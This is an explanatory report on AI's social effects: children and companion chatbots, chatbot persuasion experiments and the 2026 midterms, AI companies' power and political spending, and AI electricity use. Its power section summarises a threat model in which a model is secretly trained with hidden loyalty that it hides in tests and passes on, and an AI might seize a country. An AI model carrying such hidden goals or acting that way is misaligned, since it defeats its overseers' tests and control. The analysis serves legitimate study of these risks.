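One of the few experiments with young adolescents examined how a chatbot talks. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. All of them read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose ideas classmates had ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot talked like a best friend, saying that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it was kind but said that AI has no feelings, and spoke about students in general. In both, it encouraged the student to raise the problem with the group.

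Among the children who gave a clear answer, 67 per cent preferred the friendly chatbot, 14 per cent preferred the plainer one and 19 per cent liked both equally. Parents choosing for their child were twice as likely as the children to prefer the plainer one, but more than half still chose the friendly one. The children felt emotionally closer to the friendly chatbot, with an average rating of 3.6 out of 5 against 2.8 for the plainer one, and trusted it somewhat more.

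Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both chatbots similarly helpful, which would mean that a company could make its chatbot less like a friend without making it much less helpful to children. The evidence for this is weak, because the friendly chatbot scored 4.3 for helpfulness and the other 3.9. This gap was larger than the one for trust and only narrowly missed statistical significance.

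The most worrying result is that children who preferred the friendly chatbot had worse family relationships than those who preferred the plainer one, by about half a standard deviation, and more anxiety, by about two-thirds of one. They did not have significantly more symptoms of depression. Only about 35 children preferred the plainer chatbot, so these differences are imprecise. The experiment measured what children liked after a few minutes of reading, not whether a lonely child's preference for a warm chatbot leads to comfort or to dependence.

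### Trials and long-term studies

Trials of chatbot use have mostly recruited adults. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat daily for three weeks with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. The two groups, 183 people in all, did not differ overall in loneliness or in their relationships with other people, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial this small and short would miss a modest effect, or one that takes a year to develop.

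beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes another trial, in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either chatting with a chatbot, texting a fellow student or writing a short journal entry. 404 Media, which published an article of the same title, reports that loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted another student, a better result than the chatbot group had. So the effect of a chatbot may depend on what it replaces. A teenager loses something if an evening with a chatbot replaces one with friends, but perhaps nothing if they would have spent it alone.

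A group at Arizona State University raises the same concern in an article in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health, which ASU News covered in *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. They argue that teenagers learn to handle conflict and rejection through difficult conversations with other people, and that a chatbot which always agrees gives them no practice. Two of the co-authors are high-school students. Despite the headline, the group argues how harm might arise but does not measure it.

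Long-term surveys give some support to this argument. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Continued use of the chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people accounted for the link. But 63 per cent of the users did not complete the second survey, and the study did not assign chatbot use at random. Losing a group of friends, for example, could cause someone to see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot.

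The most relevant long-term study in Nagata and colleagues' review followed adolescents in China. It found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Across the studies they review, distress more consistently precedes heavy use than follows it. The reason for using a chatbot also seems to matter. Young adults who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning were less so.

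The results are more favourable for chatbots that researchers designed to improve health. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants and found a small-to-moderate fall in distress. The average chatbot user ended up less distressed than about 64 per cent of the comparison group. The benefit was most consistent for chatbots that choose from prepared replies. The results were inconclusive for chatbots that write their own, as ChatGPT does. The review covers "adolescents and young adults", defined as people aged 15 to 39, so it provides little evidence about children under 15.

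A newer review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, covers chatbots that deliver a standard form of talking therapy. It found a benefit for depression similar to the one Feng and colleagues found, but no benefit for anxiety, where they had found one.

None of these trials could detect a change in suicides. If half of Feng and colleagues' participants used a chatbot for a month each, we would expect about 0.1 suicides among them at the rate assumed earlier. Even a chatbot that tripled the risk would probably cause no deaths during the trials. The average effect on teenagers' mood and the risk of a rare disaster such as suicide therefore need separate evidence.

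### Young people without other help

Four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year report receiving no mental health services, according to AJMC (2026). For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. The Arizona State group accept that chatbots can be useful to teenagers who live in rural areas, have a disability, are LGBTQIA+ or have little access to counselling. One teenager told them that AI is cheaper than a therapist.

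In the survey by McBain and colleagues, young people who used chatbots had more contact with doctors than non-users, the opposite of what we would expect if chatbots mainly served those without care. Many seem to use a chatbot as well as professional help, perhaps at night or between appointments. That may still be valuable, but it is different from helping young people who have no care. No trial described here tested chatbots specifically on children who had no other help. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of evidence on young people, cautions that findings from adults do not necessarily apply to adolescents.

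### The precedent of social media

The dispute over social media's effects on teenagers is older than the one over chatbots and still unresolved. One lesson from the social media research, according to Nagata and colleagues, is that hours of use may matter less than whether a young person has lost control of their use and continues despite the harm. Surveys that ask only how often teenagers use chatbots could miss this loss of control.

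The courts have been slow too. The lead case in California's coordinated suits over social media dates from 2022, and Crowell & Moring's *California cases to watch in 2026* still listed the litigation as unresolved. Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general over its treatment of teenagers in August 2026. Australia has gone further and begun to enforce a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Both the settlement and the ban came before researchers had agreed on how much social media harms the average teenager.

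Chatbots may be harder to study because they change quickly. The Arizona State group is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners, and will follow them for 18 months using data from their phones. In that time, a chatbot can change a great deal or its owner can go out of business. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy five months after researchers finished year-long surveys of its users.

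## Disinformation: persuasion experiments and real elections

The fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon moved markets because some people briefly believed it. AI can also mislead people when nobody intends it to, change their minds without false claims, or make them doubt things that are true.

Disinformation, in the strict sense, is a claim that someone makes or spreads knowing it is false, for example with a fake photograph of ballots in a rubbish skip. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong closing time for a polling station has made a mistake, since nobody meant to deceive the voter, but the voter may still miss the vote. Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind, and it can rely entirely on true claims, as when a chatbot gives ten accurate arguments for a tax cut and omits every argument against it. People can also lose trust in genuine evidence. Once voters know that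 anyone can fake a video, a politician filmed taking a bribe can call the recording a fake.

Public worry is mostly about deliberate deception, but the best experiments are about persuasion.

### The experiments of December 2025

In December 2025 the journals Science and Nature each published a large study of political persuasion by chatbots. The Science paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. These conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimate a shift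 of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the initial shift in their views.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages had no clear advantage over a generic one. But it found no clear gain from interaction either, which conflicts with the British result. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the studies that disagree with theirs about interaction as smaller.

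Information increased persuasion the most. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so a group with little money could do the same without any AI company noticing.

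The Nature study, by Lin and colleagues, was about candidates rather than policies. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. This happened even before the 2024 US presidential election, when chatbots argued for Donald Trump to Kamala Harris's supporters and for Harris to Trump's. Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that such dialogues "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions". Petrova's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (2025) reports that chatbots often did better than television advertisements. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not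 appear in real political settings. People who don't expect an argument might resist it less, or they might end the chat.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims the models made, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

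But David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of good ones. To test whether falsehoods themselves persuade, the researchers told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

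The errors may also favour one side. Nature Asia quotes a commentary on the Nature study in which Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because the models contain more information about some subjects than others.

### AI against debating champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four newer experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members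 of the public by 8.2.

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. They were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up whether few or many of its claims were inaccurate, so carelessness would do little to hurt its credibility.

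In the last experiment, participants could give some of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence, so AI can change what people do as well as what they say.

Most of the effect later disappeared. Five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's remaining effect was small, but still a lot for one conversation of about 14 minutes. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

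### From an experiment to an election

A persuasive chatbot can change an election only if it reaches voters, but the experiments recruited and paid their participants. In a survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026, only 8 per cent said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). About half of American adults use chatbots for any purpose. In May, 15 per cent of registered voters said they planned to ask a chatbot for political information, and caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, expects many more to see AI answers at the top of a Google search.

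A chatbot must then hold voters' attention. The British participants in 2025 could have left after two exchanges and kept their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many of them must have found the conversation interesting. However, they had already set aside time for a study, whereas people who open a chatbot on their own mostly want a fact. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research on real conversations in which users asked for political facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for.

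In the experiments, participants heard from only one persuader, while in a campaign voters also hear rebuttals from the opposing party, friends and newspapers. Opponents can also attack the chatbot itself. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. Merely labeling a message as AI-written may not have this effect, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling readers that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

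Finally, a change of opinion affects an election only if it changes votes. A 10-point shift could mean that everyone moved from 30 to 40 and still opposed the policy. In the 2026 experiments, though, 48 per cent of those who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI. These were policy positions, and people may be more attached to a party.

An invented example shows how much these steps matter. Suppose a state has a million voters and 8 per cent of them, or 80,000, use chatbots for election information. One in ten of these, or 8,000 people, has a long conversation with a chatbot that favours one candidate, and 10 per cent of those, or 800, switch to that candidate as a result. If 40 per cent of the switchers still support the candidate on election day a month later, 320 remain. If messages from the other side win back half of these, the chatbot has changed 160 votes. Each changed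 vote adds one to one candidate's total and takes one from the other's, so the margin moves by 320 votes, or 0.03 percentage points.

Now suppose that all 80,000 have the conversation the day before the election and hear nothing from the other side. Then 8,000 people switch and the margin moves by 1.6 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. The conversation is equally persuasive in both cases, but the margin moves 50 times as much in the second. We can't learn which case is closer to reality just by running better experiments on persuasion.

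### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Experts had predicted that the 2024 US presidential election would be the "first AI election", with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) flooding voters (The Fulcrum, *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats*, 2026). At least in advertising, the surge came two years later. Campaigns spent 187 million dollars promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). That puts 2024 spending at about 60,000 dollars. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90 per cent of the 2026 advertisements.

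Much of this advertising was humour or exaggeration rather than disinformation. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) gives the example of a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles appearing as Batman, which nobody would mistake for news footage. Other advertisements were misleading. *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a conservative non-profit group released AI-generated attacks that distorted the words and positions of Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas.

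Talarico, one of the election's most deepfaked candidates, won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. The election results suggest that AI advertising can't rescue an unpopular party, but they are weak evidence that the ads had no effect, because Republicans might have lost by more without them. Campaigns also tend to attack the opponents they fear most, so a heavily deepfaked candidate may have been strong to begin with.

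An effect of half a percentage point would be almost impossible to see in the final count, because the economy and the candidates can move far more votes. To detect it, a campaign or platform would have to choose at random which areas saw the advertisements. Without such a trial, the evidence from real elections remains much weaker than that from experiments.

### State influence operations

Governments have also used AI to plant false stories. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated articles in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operatives used ChatGPT to write the articles and invent seven reporters (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the writing was convincing enough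 for legitimate outlets to publish it.

The operation is clearly deliberate deception, and it shows one way around the problem of reach: a local newspaper already has readers who trust it, while a new website has none. The number of articles does not show how many people read them or changed their minds. Other covert operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study. These conversations are closer to what worked in the experiments.

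Nobody knows how many operations go undetected. OpenAI can monitor accounts on its own service but not a model that a government runs on its own computers, so the known cases may be the careless ones.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same ability to produce facts quickly can help people who hold false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs and another in which it persuaded people to adopt them. Which of these happens depends on the instructions chosen by whoever runs the chatbot.

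The main chatbots currently tend to correct election myths. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested six of them between February and August 2026 with false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and the like. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that the chatbots consistently disputed these claims. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves, so a voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may get a wrong answer.

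Chatbots are also fairly accurate about how to vote. Bode and Groome report a study by Kevin Greene of Princeton University in which answers about the time, place and rules of voting were mostly about 92 to 95 per cent accurate. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. At those rates, if 20 million Americans each asked one such question, 1 to 1.6 million would get a wrong answer. Many of these errors would be harmless, and some voters might otherwise have asked a neighbour who was wrong more often. By comparison, the persuasive models in the 2025 experiments were wrong about one time in five.

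### Are the fears overblown?

Sceptics argue that false content was already plentiful before chatbots existed. People who wanted to believe that an election was stolen could find thousands of posts saying so, and those who don't want to believe it rarely look. If AI makes such posts ten times as common, readers still have no more time to read them. A false story also needs somebody to distribute it, and AI reduces the work of writing without making an audience easier to find. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree, noting in their 2026 study that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more than quality.

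This argument is convincing for fake articles and videos, which compete for attention with everything else online, but less so for chatbots, which already have an audience. The company behind a popular chatbot, or a government putting pressure on that company, could decide which positions the chatbot argues for when people use it. The danger is limited for now because only a small share of people ask chatbots about elections, but that share could grow quickly.

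The other objection to the sceptics is that they look for the wrong damage. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real. Election officials share this worry, according to survey data that Bode and Groome describe, and regard public trust as their most valuable asset.

Suppose a voter sees 100 political videos, 5 of them fake. If she believes them all, she is wrong 5 times. If she becomes suspicious and rejects 20 of them at random, she will on average reject 1 fake and 19 genuine ones. She still believes the other 4 fakes, so she is wrong 23 times. Suspicion only helps people who can tell fake videos from genuine ones, and the Brennan Center's tests show that the tools that might help them are unreliable too.

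Studies of single elections would miss this kind of damage because they usually compare voters who saw a piece of content with voters who did not. If everyone's trust in genuine video fell by two percentage points a year, the two groups would look the same in every study, even after ten years, when trust had fallen by 20 points. Surveys could record a long decline in trust in institutions, but they would not show how much AI had contributed, because such trust can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. The harm is plausible but has not been reliably measured. To measure it, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and test whether they still accept genuine recordings, ideally in countries where AI-generated content spread at different times.

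## Concentration of power in companies and governments

Power is the ability to get one's way even if others would object. A company has some power over its chatbot's users if it can choose which political positions the chatbot argues for. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people hold it, or when everyone else loses the means to resist those who do.

AI could concentrate power in at least three forms. The first is market power, a company's ability to raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. The second is political influence, by which AI's critics usually mean using wealth from AI to change who wins elections or which laws pass. The third is a few people's ability to control an army or a government department without many others' cooperation, as a president might if machines replaced soldiers in carrying out orders. Researchers can study the first two using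 data from markets and elections, but the case about the third still rests mainly on argument.

### Chips, cloud computing and models

A company needs specialised chips, and data centres to run them, to offer a leading AI model. Nvidia sells most of the chips, though Google and Amazon design their own. Customers who dislike Nvidia's prices therefore have alternatives, but all three companies depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, to make their most advanced designs.

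Many companies rent computing power over the internet from cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 per cent of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*). These three also compete hard with one another. In the third quarter, Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. Amazon still took in 46 billion dollars of the 168 billion dollar market, or 27 per cent (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). The market includes ordinary websites and databases, so these shares are only a rough guide to who controls computing for AI.

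The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google also designs chips, rents out data centres and owns the search engine through which many people first encounter AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have had to raise money and rent computing power from larger companies, some of which sell competing models.

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 gives an idea of the sums involved. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company offered 980 million shares at 83 dollars each, about 81 billion dollars in all, and that the first day's trading valued it at roughly 1.75 trillion dollars. The accounts it had to publish before the sale showed third-quarter revenue of 17 billion dollars and about 895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs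 jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years to earn revenue equal to those commitments.

Few newcomers could make such commitments, which helps to protect Anthropic from new competitors. But the commitments also make Anthropic vulnerable, because it may still owe the money if its growth keeps slowing. Much of that money will go to the companies that own the chips and data centres.

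### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies spend more on lobbying every year, but the sums are small for them, and they could easily afford to spend many times more. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about 7.5 million dollars on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Anthropic alone takes in that much revenue in about an hour. Meta spent 5.9 million dollars in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

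AI companies and their investors have also begun to fund super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms at more than 180 million dollars, including gifts to groups that do not name their donors. According to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), super PACs focused on AI had reported spending 72.3 million dollars by 6 November. That is about 2 per cent of all outside spending on House and Senate races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts at 3.69 billion dollars.

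The reported figure is probably too low. According to an analysis by The Intercept, described in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the largest network, Leading the Future, passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The network also ended the election with more than $20 million unspent.

By Gage's figures, groups that want tighter rules or oppose the industry's power spent 44.4 million dollars, while groups opposed to strict regulation spent 27.9 million. This contradicts the complaint of an activist quoted by POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic gave 40 million to an organisation on the pro-regulation side. On the other side, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave 25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together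 gave 25 million. Rivalry between these donors limits what any of them can get from Congress, but a handful of people who made their money from AI still funded much of the debate about how to regulate it.

Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them. These losses don't prove that the industry can't buy elections, because Democrats won in a landslide and flipped more than 40 House seats. The Anthropic-funded network backed candidates of both parties, and Gage finds that its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost, as we would expect if AI money had made no difference. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

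A super PAC's win rate is an even worse guide. Fairshake, the main group funded by the cryptocurrency industry, boasted that it had backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors are closely following the cryptocurrency industry's methods.

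Money may have mattered more in the primaries, when parties choose their candidates and fewer people vote. The two largest AI networks spent 21.3 million dollars for or against a single Democrat, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's state legislature. He lost, and other legislators may conclude that writing such a bill is politically risky, although Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

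Voters had a clearer say on the industry when they voted on it directly. They went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to Gage. Advertisements for candidates could be about other subjects, so someone persuaded by one was not necessarily voting on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

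### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, perhaps a single person, take over a country, even an established democracy.

Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Such refusals are not reliable, since plenty of coups have succeeded, but the need for accomplices has surely prevented many others.

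The argument then requires AI to become good enough to replace the people who might refuse, though plotters would not have to replace everyone. AI that could plan operations, watch opponents and break into computer networks might allow a few hundred loyal soldiers to do what used to take many thousands. Plotters would still need those soldiers because software can't occupy streets, and armies buy equipment so slowly that a plan to replace whole regiments with robots would be visible for years.

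A small group would also have to control these systems, and Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys him rather than the law. An executive could secretly train a model to serve him but behave normally in tests, and if that model helped build later ones, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. Or the leaders of an AI company could keep their best system to themselves and set huge numbers of copies to work on weapons and strategy while everyone else had weaker tools.

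Competing developers make this last possibility less likely, because a government that learned of a plot could turn to another company's AI for help. An AI system firmly trained to reject illegal orders might also refuse to take part, and might do so more reliably than a conscript, who can be bribed or frightened. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. The plotter would then have to give the AI enough power that it could take the country for itself. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one who went ahead would expose everyone to a takeover by AI as well as by a person.

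Finally, someone in such a position would have to attempt a coup, and the remaining courts, officials and foreign governments would have to fail to stop it. Most presidents and chief executives never attempt one, but many people could hold such positions over the coming decades, and only one of them would have to succeed.

For a reader who accepts the point about accomplices, three steps remain: AI becomes capable enough, a few people control it, and one of them tries and succeeds. If each step has an even chance, assuming the steps before it have happened, the overall chance is one in eight, compared with one in a thousand if each has a 10 per cent chance. A reader with either estimate might reasonably want some precautions.

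People could also lose their leverage without any plot, as institutions come to need them less, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

### AI Now's case against the companies

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, regards the power of AI companies as the central problem with AI. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

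The institute's explanation starts in about 2012, when researchers began to find that they could improve AI by giving existing methods more data and computing power. Google, Microsoft and a few others already had more of both than anyone else, and they had ways to sell the results. The institute argues that these companies then hired the leading researchers and steered the field towards ever larger models, which only they and the developers they fund could afford. Owners of data centres also profit from the boom whichever model people prefer. In the institute's view, talk of human-level AI and of a race with China helps the companies win subsidies and avoid scrutiny.

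The institute also argues that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us", for example in hiring, banking and immigration enforcement. The people being assessed often can't see how these systems work or challenge the results. The Dutch families whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud are one example.

The institute wrote in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and that none were on the horizon, but Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, followed by a loss in the third. This mistake barely weakens the main argument, since a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue has more power than one that is running out of money.

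A more serious weakness is that the power to sell AI differs from the power to use it on people. The Dutch tax authority would have had the same power over those families if it had bought its software from ten small competing firms. The families needed a fair appeal, which competition between suppliers would not have provided. So *Artificial Power* makes a good case that the companies have too much power, but a weaker one that this power is the central problem. For that, it would also have to show that control over AI's direction causes the other harms.

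### Rivals and free models

The best evidence against an AI monopoly is how quickly competitors catch up. Some of these competitors are open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If Anthropic or OpenAI doubled its prices, many customers could switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind, which no company can take away once they have downloaded it.

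The gap is wider in some areas. The research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), and hacking is one of the skills that would matter most in a coup. Both estimates also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies have built but not released, which matter much more for the risk of a coup than for prices.

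A free model as good as the best closed one would still not give everyone equal power, because running it takes chips and electricity. Suppose a charity can afford to run 10 copies of an open-weight model that does 80 per cent as much useful work per hour as the best closed model, and a large company runs 100,000 copies of the closed one. The company gets 12,500 times as much work done. If the charity ran 10 copies of the closed model instead, the company would still get 10,000 times as much done, so nearly all of the difference comes from who can pay for computing. Free models may even enrich the owners of data centres by giving more people a reason to rent computing power, which may be one reason Amazon gives a model away.

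Many kinds of power do not depend on having a good AI model. A family accused of benefit fraud can use a free chatbot to write an excellent appeal, but an official still decides whether to read it. Striking gives workers bargaining power because their employer needs their labor. If AI can do their jobs, giving each worker a copy of the AI doesn't restore that power.

### A harm that looks like success

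Economists can study thousands of mergers to learn whether they raise prices. Nobody has yet used AI to overthrow a government, so researchers estimating how likely that is can only study ordinary coups, in which the plotters needed many accomplices, and guess how much difference AI would make.

The early signs that a company is gaining too much power are also ambiguous. It gains customers, earns more and hires more lobbyists, but so does a company that makes a better product. Anthropic's arrival among the ten largest cloud providers can be seen as new competition for Amazon or as the rise of another giant, and is probably both.

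Fear of a super PAC can influence lawmakers without leaving a public record. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage in Congress comes from this fear. If a legislator drops an AI bill because of what happened to Bores, the influence won't appear in any vote or election result, and the super PAC may not have to spend any money in that legislator's district.

Market shares and campaign spending are easy to collect, but other measures would be more useful for judging the danger of concentrated power. Regulators could test how long a large customer would need to switch AI suppliers. Parliaments could ask how many people in an army or a tax office would have to cooperate for an illegal order to take effect, and whether that number is falling as AI takes over their work.

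## Climate: electricity use, emissions and possible savings

AI's effect on the climate is easier to measure than its effect on who holds power, because every data centre has an electricity meter and engineers know how much carbon dioxide each kind of power station emits. But people often confuse four quantities: the energy used by one chatbot query, by training one model, by all AI, and by all data centres, which also run email, banking and video streaming. One watt-hour runs a 100-watt television for 36 seconds, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours.

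### From one prompt to all data centres

Google's study *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini chatbot in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, less than a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, spare machines kept ready for surges in demand, and cooling and other overheads. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, which is closer to how earlier studies worked, would have given a figure of 0.10 watt-hours.

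The median is the energy used by a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the total. A few long or difficult prompts use far more energy than the rest, which raises the average without changing the median.

Google's figure also leaves out training. The training energy per query depends on how many queries the model answers before it is replaced. Suppose training takes 50 gigawatt-hours (0.05 TWh). According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025 (IEA (2026)). If one model answered all of those prompts for a year, its training would add about 0.05 watt-hours to each. If the company replaced the model after 40 days, training would add 0.5 watt-hours, twice what Google measured for answering. The IEA judges that, across the industry, running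 models now takes more energy than training them.

The type of task affects electricity use even more. The IEA estimates that the chips running one open-weight model use about 0.05 watt-hours to write a short text and about 50 watt-hours, 1,000 times as much, when the model reasons through a multi-step task as an agent (a system that plans and acts on its own). The second figure is only a rough guide.

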